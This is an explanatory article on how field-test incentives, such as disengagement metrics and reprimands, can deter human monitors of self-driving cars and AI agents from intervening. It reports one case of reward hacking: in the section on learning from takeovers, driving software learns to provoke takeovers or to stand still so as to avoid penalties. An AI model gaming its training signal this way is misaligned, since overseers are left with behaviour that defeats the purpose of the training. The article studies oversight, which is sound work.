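# How the incentives of field testing can undermine human oversight of AI

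## What field trials ask of the people who monitor them

A field trial tests a system in the real setting where its makers want it to work, and its errors can affect people there. Companies run field trials of self-driving cars on public roads and of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside working computer systems. Many such trials rely on a monitor, a person who watches the system and can stop or override it. The monitor's job can conflict with the goals of the trial, which requires long stretches in which the system acts alone, because the monitor must interrupt those stretches when something goes wrong. If each interruption sets the trial back enough, monitors may learn to step in late or not at all.

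The person monitoring a test car, usually called a safety driver, may have only a second or so to choose between preventing a possible accident and letting the test continue. Imagine a car travelling at 40 miles an hour along a city street, with a safety driver behind the wheel and an engineer in the back. The driver notices the car starting to drift towards a row of parked vehicles. The software has corrected drifts like this before, though never one quite so wide. If the driver takes the wheel, the automated driving switches off and the car returns to its lane, but the engineer doesn't see what the software would have done next. If the driver waits, the engineer finds out, but the car covers 18 metres every second and someone may be about to open the door of a parked vehicle. *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar real case. One of the 26 safety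 drivers interviewed in China admitted to occasionally letting an oddly behaving car carry on, when no other cars were about, to see what it would do.

### Monitors, interventions and disengagements

The California DMV's testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2026), define a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who watches the road, supervises the car and can take over immediately. An intervention is any act by which a monitor stops, overrides or takes over from the system. In a test car, that usually means braking, accelerating or steering.

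A disengagement occurs when a car's automated driving is switched off, either by the monitor or by the system itself. Some writers use the word more narrowly. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) reserves it for cases in which a malfunction or a safety concern obliges the driver to take over, so switching the system off at the end of a shift would not count. The definition matters when disengagements are counted. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* cites the overreporting of routine deactivations as a reason to drop disengagement reports in favour of reports of takeovers that follow a system failure.

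Monitors can make two kinds of error: needless interventions, when no harm would have occurred without them, and missed interventions, when harm is coming and the monitor steps in too late or not at all. Suppose the drift in the example happens on 100 mornings and, left alone, the car would hit a parked vehicle on two of them. A driver who always takes over makes 98 needless interventions and has no missed ones. A driver who waits until a collision looks likely makes far fewer needless interventions, but may act too late on one of the two bad mornings.

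Calling an intervention "needless" therefore describes what would have happened without it and does not criticize the driver. The 98 harmless mornings and the two dangerous ones may look the same when the driver has to decide, and taking over every time may well be the right policy. The cautious driver and the patient one differ in their intervention threshold, which is how likely harm must seem before the monitor steps in. Lowering the threshold leads to more needless interventions but fewer missed ones, and raising it does the reverse. Better information or more skill can reduce both errors.

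Discussing the car cases also requires terms for degrees of automation. The standard terms are the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). According to Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises throughout, and from Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system may hand control back to a driver after some warning, but a Level 4 system has to reach safety without the driver's help, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021).

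These levels describe what a finished system should do, and a car under test is not finished. Under the California DMV text, an autonomous test vehicle keeps that status when a monitor is aboard, so a Level 4 prototype may carry a person whose duties resemble those of a Level 2 driver. That person cannot count on the car to prompt them to take over. When the Level 4 test cars that Chu and colleagues describe met a situation they could not handle, they would pull over or enter some other safe state without prompting the driver to take control. The driver had to judge whether the car could cope and, if not, intervene before the danger arrived.

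### What a trial is for

The most obvious purpose of a field trial is to find faults. Developers expect a system to make mistakes on the road, because simulations and closed tracks leave out much of what happens there. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes the Uber and Tesla vehicles in two fatal crashes as effectively in public beta-testing. Long runs help find faults because rare ones take many miles to appear, and each takes time to play out. An engineer who sees only the first half-second of a drift knows that something went wrong, but not whether the software would have detected and corrected it.

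Trials also supply training data. Raji and Dobbe give the example of Uber, which hired test drivers to log thousands of miles and used the data to develop its models. They treat this as a case of what AI researchers call safe exploration, the problem of limiting harm while a system is still learning, and they stress that pedestrians and other motorists carry the risk. Uninterrupted runs are particularly useful for training, too, because they record the consequences of the system's own choices, including its recoveries. After a takeover, the record contains a human driver's choices, so it doesn't show how the system would have fared. It can still show what a competent person did instead, and Chu and colleagues report that development teams analyse takeovers to locate defects.

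A company may run a trial to demonstrate safety, and regulators can require that trial to cover a minimum distance. Under the rules California adopted in April 2026, an autonomous vehicle manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each phase must cover 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the total for a light vehicle at 100,000 miles or more before driverless commercial service. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

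Such distances are large but provide only modest evidence of safety. If an event has not happened in *n* miles, a common statistical rule of thumb gives about 3/*n* per mile as its highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence. Fifty thousand miles without a crash are thus compatible with a crash about every 17,000 miles, which is far worse than the record of ordinary drivers. The estimate also depends on the software and driving conditions staying the same throughout.

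Interventions weaken the inference further. If a monitor took control a dozen times during those 50,000 miles, the clean record reflects the car and the monitor together, and it is poor evidence of how the car would perform alone. California's mileage minimum, as the department summarises it, counts test miles whether or not the monitor intervened. The incentive to avoid interventions comes from the next step, when the company has to argue that the car can operate without a person in the driver's seat.

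Finally, a trial can show progress to outsiders, such as investors deciding whether to fund another year or officials deciding whether to extend a permit. They want a figure they can follow from one year to the next. Distance per intervention is attractive because it is simple and rises as the car's software improves, but it also rises when monitors wait longer before stepping in.

A serious crash can end a trial and its supply of data, so a company has strong reasons to want dangerous situations stopped. The difficulty is in the many doubtful situations, like the drift, where stopping has a definite downside and only might prevent harm.

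### How a trial can discourage intervention

One reason monitors may hold back from taking over is that they want to be useful, and a takeover ends the sequence the engineers wanted to observe. They may do so even without a penalty for taking over. Companies may openly ask for this restraint, and for a sensible technical reason. One driver told Chu and colleagues that the company wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers" so that it could learn how the car reacted. Such monitors have to both protect people and collect good observations, and in doubtful cases these two jobs call for opposite actions.

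When a company reports or publishes interventions per mile, every takeover also worsens its score, whether it prevented a collision or proved needless. Managers who want a better figure can improve the software, but they can also choose easier roads, reclassify some takeovers, or let monitors know that the number is too high. Telling monitors this makes them less willing to intervene, while the published figure makes the car look more capable.

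The third route is personal trouble for the monitor. A takeover may lead to a form to fill in, a review of the video, questions from an engineer who thought it was unnecessary, or a reprimand. A successful takeover is hard to defend because it prevents the event that would have justified it, so once the driver in the example has steered back into the lane, there is no collision to point to. If a monitor misses a needed intervention and no harm results, the lapse may attract no attention.

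These consequences fall on different people. Lost data hurts the engineers and a poor score hurts the company, and both affect the monitor only indirectly, through instructions, targets, the mood in the car or a wish to do the job well. A reprimand affects the monitor directly. Removing one source of pressure can therefore leave others in place. A company might promise never to discipline a driver for taking over, but still seat an engineer in the back who is visibly disappointed each time it happens. Or it might abolish its public score and keep an internal one.

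Other pressures encourage monitors to intervene, and the strongest may be the risk of injury when they ride in the vehicle they are testing. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) relays US workplace-safety records, obtained by the news site TechCrunch, that list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox test vehicles in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. The risk of such injuries gives monitors a personal reason to take over early, regardless of what the engineers want. Monitors lack that reason when they work from a remote control room or watch a software agent whose mistakes affect other people.

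A monitor may have good reason to wait. Grabbing the wheel or braking hard can cause a collision, for instance with a vehicle close behind, and a skilled monitor will sometimes judge correctly that the car is handling the situation. A trial's incentives are a problem when they deter monitors from interventions they would otherwise have made for safety.

### Deterrence and inattention

A monitor may fail to act in time for two reasons. One is deterrence, where the monitor sees the problem but holds back to avoid the negative consequences of intervening. The other is inattention, where the monitor misses the problem or notices it too late because of distraction, fatigue or the boredom of watching a machine that usually works.

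In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. A system that performs well can cause the same lapse in attention without a phone. Quartz quoted the testing firm AMCI as warning that the faultless first minutes of Tesla's Full Self-Driving lead to "dangerous complacency".

Over-trust lies between these explanations. A monitor may be watching the road and see the car drift, yet believe that the software will correct it. US investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes of the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. Raji and Dobbe discuss the crash as a version of this problem, and point out that people struggle to know when their own judgement is better than the system's if nobody has made the system's limits clear. Over-trust is closer to inattention than to deterrence, since the monitor has not recognised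 the danger and is not suppressing a wish to act. It differs from inattention because the monitor is looking but fails to understand the danger.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shorter shifts, a second person in the car and a camera that detects a wandering gaze may all help a driver who has stopped looking. They do little for a driver who is staring at the hazard and thinking about last week's reprimand. That driver needs a change in the consequences of intervening, which would not help a colleague who is watching a video. Over-trust calls mainly for training and honest information about where the system fails.

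These causes can reinforce one another. Monitors who have learned to let small oddities pass have less reason to watch for them, and may in time stop noticing them. A company that judges its monitors mainly by uninterrupted miles may also be slow to check whether they are paying attention, since inattentive and patient drivers both produce long runs. Anyone who investigates a late takeover should therefore expect to find more than one cause.

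### What would count as evidence of deterrence

A low number of interventions proves very little, because it could reflect better software, easier routes, lighter traffic, or tired or frightened drivers. Even a late takeover is ambiguous when the only record is the moment the automated driving switched off.

To show that a monitor was deterred from intervening in a particular case, an investigator would need evidence that the monitor noticed the danger, had time to act, and held back because acting would have had unwelcome consequences. Eye-tracking, cabin video, a remark to the engineer, or a hand that moves towards the wheel and stops can help show that the monitor noticed the danger. The vehicle's logs show how much time there was to act. The motive is hardest to establish, and may depend on messages, written instructions or the monitor's own account.

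Across many cases, the most informative test is to change the penalty for needless interventions and keep everything else the same. If monitors take over later when there is a penalty and earlier again when it is removed, while watching the road as much as before, deterrence is the natural explanation. Inattention should depend instead on things such as the time since the last break or the length of the preceding uneventful stretch. Researchers could run this test in a driving simulator, randomly assigning participants to different penalties and presenting them all with the same hazards, so that it is known which interventions were needless. Because nobody in a simulator can be hurt, the results might exaggerate how long people wait on a real road.

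When a company changes its rules on a known date during a real trial, the change provides a rougher version of the experiment. But if the company also updates the software or moves the cars to a new district that month, the effects are difficult to separate. Counting missed interventions as well as total interventions helps, because better software should reduce the number of dangerous situations, while a higher threshold for intervening leaves that number unchanged and lets more of them run on too long.

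Monitors can testify that they saw a problem and chose to wait, which no count of takeovers can show, but a small group of volunteers cannot establish how common this is. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sensitivity of the work may have discouraged their interviewees from admitting to lapses. An internal instruction to tolerate more odd behaviour is firmer evidence of pressure, but not of its effect, since drivers may ignore the instruction when they feel in danger. Accident investigations can combine video, logs and testimony in great detail, but they start from the cases that ended badly. To learn how often monitors hold back, researchers would also need records from the many drives on which someone waited and the car recovered.

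## How an intervention changes the data a trial collects

When a monitor takes over from a test car, the engineers can't observe what would otherwise have happened. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation ends before the event they are looking for has had a chance to occur. If a patient in a five-year survival study moves abroad after two years, for example, the researchers know only that the patient lived for at least two years. Similarly, if a monitor takes over after 12 miles, the engineers know only that the car went 12 miles without a collision.

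Standard methods handle the emigrant well if the move had nothing to do with the patient's health. The researchers count the two years they observed and assume that the patient would have fared much like those who stayed. This assumption fails if patients tend to leave the study because they are getting worse. Censoring is then informative, because a patient's departure is evidence of how they would have fared.

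Test driving produces both kinds. A driver may end a run at a moment unrelated to danger, by switching the system off at the end of a shift, or when a collision looks much more likely than usual, by grabbing the wheel because a cyclist has wobbled into the lane. A trial with a competent monitor therefore fails to record how the runs would have ended in the cases that would have taught the engineers most. If the driver of the drifting car takes over on all 100 mornings, the log contains 100 unfinished drifts and no record of which two would have ended in a collision.

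### How far a car must drive

Serious accidents are rare, so a trial needs a great deal of clean driving to show anything about them. Suppose a car has a constant chance *r* of failing in each mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of completing *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which for small *r* is very nearly e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *r*, a company needs a clean run so long that a car failing at rate *r* would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 and solving for the distance gives

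*n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*.

Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, this is where the 3/*n* rule of thumb comes from.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the formula requires 2.996 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The formula requires far less driving for more common events. For injuries, reported at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, it requires just under 4 million miles.

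These distances are minimums because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also estimated that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and be involved in about 96 deaths, before its rate could be measured to within 20%.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In late October Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's autonomous mileage above 300 million, as the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Waymo has thus driven a distance that looked out of reach ten years ago, but it did so in cities where it runs a taxi service, and Kalra and Paddock doubted that such a distance could be covered before release.

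Passing 275 million miles does not by itself prove that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. The formula requires a run without any deaths, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries. Its comparison implies about three crashes in that combined category, where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but it does not establish the death rate. Waymo also advises against comparing its record with a national average, because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

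The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated what happens when they change. Their method starts from how confident an assessor is in the car before any road testing and makes the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that confidence. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is already 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million miles without a death.

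Suppose the company has driven the 69 million miles and then releases new software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, the old miles count in full. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80%, 170 million. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city. A fleet's total distance combines many software versions and kinds of road, so it may be poor evidence about the newest version or kind of road. Waymo's crash comparison, for instance, covers surface streets but not freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in.

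### One trial, three failure rates

When a monitor interrupts runs in a supervised trial, an analyst has to decide what to do with those runs, and the choice can greatly change the result. This choice doesn't arise with a driverless taxi that has nobody at the wheel to cut its runs short.

Suppose engineers want to estimate how often a car would crash if it drove alone. In a trial, the car covers 100,000 miles and hits nothing, but its monitors take over more than 100 times. The engineers simulate what would have happened without each takeover, and the simulated car collides in five cases.

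An analyst who counts every takeover as a failure gets one failure per 1,000 miles. This count treats a takeover by a driver uneasy about a harmless drift the same as a collision. If the simulations are right, it overstates the collision rate twentyfold.

A second analyst leaves out the takeovers because the car never crashed. With no failures in 100,000 miles, the formula gives a 95% upper bound of one collision per 33,000 miles. An upper bound is supposed to be the worst rate that the evidence reasonably allows, but the simulations put the rate at five collisions in 100,000 miles, or one per 20,000, which is worse than the bound. The arithmetic is correct, but the analyst wrongly treats the whole distance as a fair test of the car, when the monitors had intervened the five times it was about to crash.

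The simulated rate is the best of these estimates, but it is rough because it rests on only five collisions. Even if the simulator is right about every case, the 95% upper bound is about one collision per 9,500 miles. The simulator may also be wrong. If it missed a collision in just five of the other 95 takeovers, the true rate would be one per 10,000 miles, twice the estimate.

The choice of method also affects what a company wants from the drivers who monitor its cars. If every takeover counts as a failure, the company's score improves whenever drivers hold back. If no takeover counts, drivers can step in freely, but a car that needs constant rescuing gets the same score as one that needs none. If the company simulates what would have happened without each takeover, a needless takeover doesn't count as a failure. A necessary one counts as a simulated collision, but a real collision would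 have counted too if the driver hadn't stepped in. A company that trusted its simulator would therefore gain nothing on this score by asking drivers to wait.

### Replaying a takeover in software

Counterfactual simulation means replaying a recorded situation in software to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. In the drifting car example, the engineers start with the car's log, which holds its speed and position, its sensor readings and the paths of everything moving nearby. They use the log to build a digital copy of the street and place the simulated car where the real one was just before the driver took the wheel. They then run the same version of the driving software on simulated sensor readings, without the driver's steering, until the car has returned to its lane or hit something.

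Running the replay once is rarely enough, because a small difference in speed or road grip can determine whether the car crashes or narrowly misses. Engineers can repeat the replay under slightly different conditions and report the share of runs that end in contact. They also need to record what the car hit and how hard, because hitting a pedestrian is far more serious than knocking over a traffic cone.

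Google's 2015 disengagement report to the California DMV is an early public example. Over about 424,000 miles, test drivers took over 69 times for safety reasons. When Google replayed those cases in simulation, it found 13 in which the car would have made contact with something. The same driving produced one safety takeover every 6,100 miles and one simulated contact every 33,000 miles. Google built the simulator, ran it and published the result, so readers had to take the simulated contact rate largely on trust.

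The hardest thing to simulate is how other people would have reacted. The log records their reactions to the software only until the takeover. After that, it records their reactions to the human monitor, who may have braked where the software would have kept going. Suppose the car is edging out of a side street as a van approaches, the monitor brakes, and the van passes in front at full speed. If the engineers replay the van's recorded motion in a simulation where the car keeps going, the two will collide, because the recorded van can't respond, whereas a real driver might have seen the car and slowed down. Replay can also hide a collision. If the monitor's braking made a cyclist behind swerve wide, the recorded cyclist will swerve even when the simulated car doesn't brake, and may leave a gap that lets the car avoid a crash.

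Engineers can instead give the simulated road users rules for reacting. One common rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) used it in *HAIM-DRL* to predict how traffic behind a self-driving car would respond to the car's actions. They acknowledge that their prediction leaves out multiple lanes and the differences between drivers. Differences between drivers can decide whether a near miss becomes a crash. Simulated drivers who follow the rule never look at a phone, for example, so testing software only among them can make bad software look safe.

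The longer a replay runs, the more guesses it contains. If the monitor took control half a second before impact, the replay needs few guesses, but if the monitor acted five seconds earlier, the replay may need guesses about how several people would have reacted to the car and to one another. Engineers therefore have a technical reason to prefer late takeovers, and some at Tesla have preferred them. But early takeovers are usually safer, so good simulation reduces the conflict between safety and data without removing it.

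Simulators are also difficult to check, because the outcome they have to predict never happened. Engineers can take a run that nobody interrupted, hide its last few seconds, simulate them and compare the result with the recording. Most such runs are uneventful, though, and a simulator that predicts ordinary traffic well may do badly with near-collisions. Staging dangerous encounters on a closed track, with dummies in place of people, gets closer to the cases that matter, but dummies don't try to avoid a collision as people would.

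Driverless fleets now offer a broader check, because they eventually reveal how the cars perform with nobody at the wheel. Waymo treats its crash record after deployment as validation of the methods it used to judge its cars ready. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That margin supports the company's overall judgement, but it can't confirm a simulator's prediction about any particular takeover, and a fleet-wide total could hide errors that cancel out.

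### What miles per disengagement measures

Simulating every takeover takes work, but anyone could divide miles by disengagements using the figures in California's public reports. Zhao and colleagues argue that treating the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Whether the car or the driver starts the disengagement, safety depends on the driver reacting quickly and correctly, so the count reflects the driver's ability as well as the software's. Drivers may take over needlessly because they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. They may also overlook a danger that passes by luck, so it is never counted.

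The driver alone can greatly change the number of miles per takeover, as a variation on the invented trial shows. Suppose that in 100,000 miles the car gets into five situations that would end in a collision without a takeover and 400 that look odd but would end harmlessly. A cautious driver takes over in all five and in 95 of the 400, which makes 100 takeovers, or 1,000 miles per takeover. A patient driver takes over in four of the five and in 16 of the 400, which makes 20 takeovers, or 5,000 miles per takeover. The same software scores five times better with the patient driver, even though the car has a collision.

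The driver's ability may also change as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues point out that a better car is likely to make its driver less aware of the road and more willing to trust the system, so the driver may be slower to recognise that a takeover is necessary. Disengagements would then fall partly because the car makes fewer mistakes and partly because the driver catches fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues base this argument on how people supervise machines, and do not estimate how much of any published decline it explains. Even so, a decline cannot be credited to the software alone without ruling out a change in the driver.

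They do see uses for the data. Many disengagements are near misses, and engineers can learn from them before anyone is hurt. In earlier work, the team fitted software reliability growth models, which describe how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement records. The models gave useful forecasts of future disengagements, which can help a company plan its testing. Forecasting safety is harder, because the latest update may have made the car worse even if the car has improved over many updates. A forecast built on older versions would not reflect that change until new failures occurred.

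Zhao and colleagues say that to use the counts in a safety argument, an analyst would have to remove the needless takeovers, add the dangers that nobody noticed, and work out how the drivers' supervision had changed over time. They suggest that better monitoring and log analysis might make these corrections possible. They also warn that measuring safety by the raw rate gives companies an incentive to improve the rate instead of the car.

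### Learning from takeovers

A takeover that spoils a measurement can still improve the software. The simplest way to train a car from human driving is to record an expert and have the software copy what the expert did in each situation. But the software's small errors put the car in positions that a good driver never gets into, so the recordings don't show how to recover from them. Takeovers do, because they record a competent person correcting the software's own mistakes. In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues found that software that only copied about an hour of expert driving reached its destination in 1% of test drives, while their method, which learns from takeovers, did so in 85%.

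In that method, a person sits at a steering wheel, watches the software drive and takes control whenever danger seems near. The designers do not have to write a formula for good driving. At each takeover, the training program raises the estimated value of what the person did and lowers the value of what the software was about to do. It then carries those values back to the moments before the takeover, so the software learns to avoid trouble as well as to get out of it. When the person does not intervene, the program treats the software's action as acceptable. Training took about 65 minutes, and the person was in control for roughly a quarter of the 30,000 recorded steps.

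A method like this has a loophole. Skilled human driving follows every takeover, so the situations that prompt one can acquire a high value, and the software may learn to get itself rescued. To close the loophole, Huang and colleagues charge the software a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos(*θ*),

where *θ* is the angle between the software's action and the human's, with each action written as a list of control settings such as steering and throttle. The cost is zero when the two actions point the same way, one when they are at right angles and two when they are opposed. The software therefore pays little for a takeover in which the person does almost what it was about to do, and a lot for one in which the person does the reverse.

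Without any such penalty, success in the test drives fell from 85% to 2%. The software tended to drive straight at the edge of the road, which forced the person to take over. A flat penalty of one point per takeover worked no better, because the car learned to stay where it started and did not move at all during testing. Huang and colleagues suspect that badly timed takeovers were partly responsible. In any case, standing still reliably avoids a penalty that takes no account of what the software did wrong.

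In these experiments, the software was penalized for takeovers, and the person remained free to step in. A company can therefore train its system to need less help without discouraging its monitors from intervening. The method worked better with frequent interventions, and success dropped to about 40% when the person took over less often and for longer stretches. This counts against the assumption that a monitor who holds back always produces more useful data. Holding back may help engineers measure what a system can do alone, but it can also deprive the system of corrections.

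The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each of these variants only once, in a simulator that capped the car's speed at 40 kilometres an hour. In a second simulator, after much less training, the full method succeeded in only 38% of test drives.

Deterring a monitor from intervening also does more harm in this kind of training. Huang and colleagues assume an expert who rarely fails to take over when the software does something unsafe, and their limit on the danger during training depends on that assumption. A driver who sees a bad drift but waits, for fear of a reprimand, violates the assumption. The program then records the drift as acceptable driving, and if the car happens to recover, nothing in the log marks the drift as a mistake.

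## How rewards and penalties shift the moment of intervention

A driver who expects trouble over a needless takeover has a reason to wait until harm looks more likely, and a simple model shows how much more likely. Suppose a monitor believes that a situation has a chance *p* of ending in harm if nobody steps in. Stepping in costs the monitor C_needless if the situation would have ended well, and waiting costs C_missed if it ends badly. The other two outcomes, a justified intervention and a harmless wait, cost nothing. The expected cost of stepping in is then (1 − *p*) × C_needless, and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × C_missed. Stepping in is the cheaper choice when *p* exceeds the intervention threshold:

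p* = C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed).

If a needless intervention counts as a loss of 1 unit for the monitor and a missed one as a loss of 999, the threshold for intervening is a 1/1,000, or 0.1%, chance of harm. The monitor should step in even if 998 of 1,000 such situations would end harmlessly. If a reprimand raises the loss from a needless intervention to 10, the threshold rises to 10/1,009, or about 1%. The monitor still considers a missed intervention about a hundred times worse than a needless one, but now also lets the car continue when the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 1%. In 1,000 situations that each carry a 0.5% chance of harm, a monitor who would otherwise step in every time never does so for fear of a reprimand, and about five of the situations end in harm.

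The formula includes only the monitor's own losses, so a pedestrian's injury counts only as far as the monitor cares about it or might suffer for it, for example by losing a job. Moving the monitor from the car to a remote control room might cut the monitor's loss from a missed intervention to a tenth, which would shift the threshold as much as the reprimand does.

A justified intervention may also bring a reprimand, because it is hard to defend, but this barely changes the threshold. If every intervention carries a penalty of 10, justified or not, the threshold is 10/999, still about 1%.

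When harm looks likely, the reprimand makes no difference. If a child runs into the road, the chance of harm is far above either threshold, so the driver brakes. This fits what some test drivers report, which is that they ignore company guidance in emergencies. But many emergencies begin as situations where harm is uncertain, and a driver with a higher threshold intervenes later in those.

### What a short delay costs

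A car travelling at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres a second, is 30 metres from an obstacle. Hard braking, at 0.92 g, slows it by 9.0 metres a second every second. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* stops in *v*²/2*a*, which here is 22.4 metres. If braking starts at once, the car stops with 7.6 metres to spare. At 45 mph it covers that distance in 0.38 seconds, so any longer delay causes a collision.

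If braking starts after *t* seconds, the car has already covered *vt* metres, and it reaches the obstacle at a speed of

√(*v*² − 2*a*(30 − *vt*)).

With a half-second delay, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 15 mph. With a one-second delay, it hits at about 34 mph, and after a second and a half it has already hit at the full 45 mph. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so increasing the delay from half a second to one second makes the impact about five times as energetic.

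The delay that a reprimand causes depends on how fast the danger becomes clear. Suppose the driver's estimate of the chance of harm doubles every 0.15 seconds. It takes half a second to rise from 0.1% to 1%. If the car is 30 metres from the obstacle when the estimate passes 0.1%, the delay turns a safe stop into a 15 mph collision. The doubling time is invented. A danger that develops more slowly would cause a longer delay but would usually also leave the driver more room.

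Even when a car requests a takeover, the request may come too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars that asked the driver to take over only about half a second before the cars left their lane. Drivers typically need about 2.7 seconds to respond.

### Recognising danger and acting on it

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the ability to recognise danger from the willingness to act on it. The theory represents everything the monitor sees as a single number *x*, which is higher when the situation looks worse. The values of *x* follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −*d*′/2 for harmless situations and +*d*′/2 for dangerous ones. The distance between the two centres, *d*′, is the monitor's sensitivity. Because the curves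 overlap, even a highly skilled monitor makes some errors.

The monitor steps in when *x* exceeds a value *c*, called the criterion. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a general formula for the criterion that earns the best average payoff. With the monitor's costs in place of payoffs, it becomes

*c* = ln(*β*)/*d*′, where *β* = [P(harmless)/P(dangerous)] × [C_needless/C_missed].

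This is the threshold rule in another form because, when *x* = *c*, the chance of harm is at the level where stepping in and waiting have the same expected loss.

The drifting car would have hit a parked vehicle on two mornings in 100. If *d*′ is 2 and the penalties are 1 for an unnecessary takeover and 999 for a missed danger, the best criterion is −1.51. The driver then takes over in 69% of the harmless drifts and misses 0.6% of the dangerous ones. When the reprimand raises the penalty for an unnecessary takeover to 10, the criterion moves to −0.36, and the driver takes over in only 26% of the harmless drifts but misses about 9% of the dangerous ones. The driver still recognises danger as well as before, because *d*′ is 2 in both cases. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* also describes the effect of rewards as a shift of the criterion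 while the two curves stay in place.

A company therefore can't rule out deterrence by showing that its drivers spot hazards well. A deterred driver could score perfectly on a test that doesn't penalize false alarms and still brake late at work.

### Experiments with payoffs

People move their criterion when payoffs change, but by less than they should according to the formula. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, about 210 people in each of two conditions did a perceptual task in which some answers earned more than others. They shifted towards the better-rewarded answer, but not far enough to earn the most. The tenfold rise in the example may therefore overstate how far a reprimand would move a real driver's threshold.

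Effort works like a small penalty for intervening. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Suppose a right answer earns 8 points, a wrong one loses 2, and the effort of working out an answer is equivalent to losing 1 point. Being right is worth 10 points more than being wrong, so the effort is worthwhile only if the person is more than 10 percentage points more likely than the AI to be right. A person who is only 5 percentage points more accurate than the AI will rationally defer to it. The paper proposes a bonus for deciding independently as a remedy.

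Two other models assign a cost to human control. In the simulations in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 reduced the time under human control. Incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 per run when the AI started in charge, and by a similar amount when the human did. When the simulated risk was high, the higher cost also improved the quality of the finished project, so a manager who looked only at the output would have missed the added harm. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a threshold that rises with the cost of switching to human control. The threshold applies to a person's readiness to override a robot, not to the chance of harm. If people override too rarely, the paper recommends alerting them or lowering the cost of switching. Both papers calculate how an efficient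 system would behave, and neither shows how people respond to a penalty.

### When danger is rare

Monitors are also slower to report danger because they see many harmless situations for every dangerous one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched for targets among distractors. When the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that participants missed rose from 7% to 30%.

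*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards answering "no target" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible results lacked the data to be included.

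Some of this shift is sensible, because the formula for *β* includes the odds that a situation is harmless, so the best criterion rises as danger becomes rarer. If both kinds of error count equally, people should demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. On the road, however, a missed hazard is far worse than a false alarm, so drivers should lower their criterion to account for the difference. Rewards seem to produce only part of this correction. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but rarity affected their performance more than reward did.

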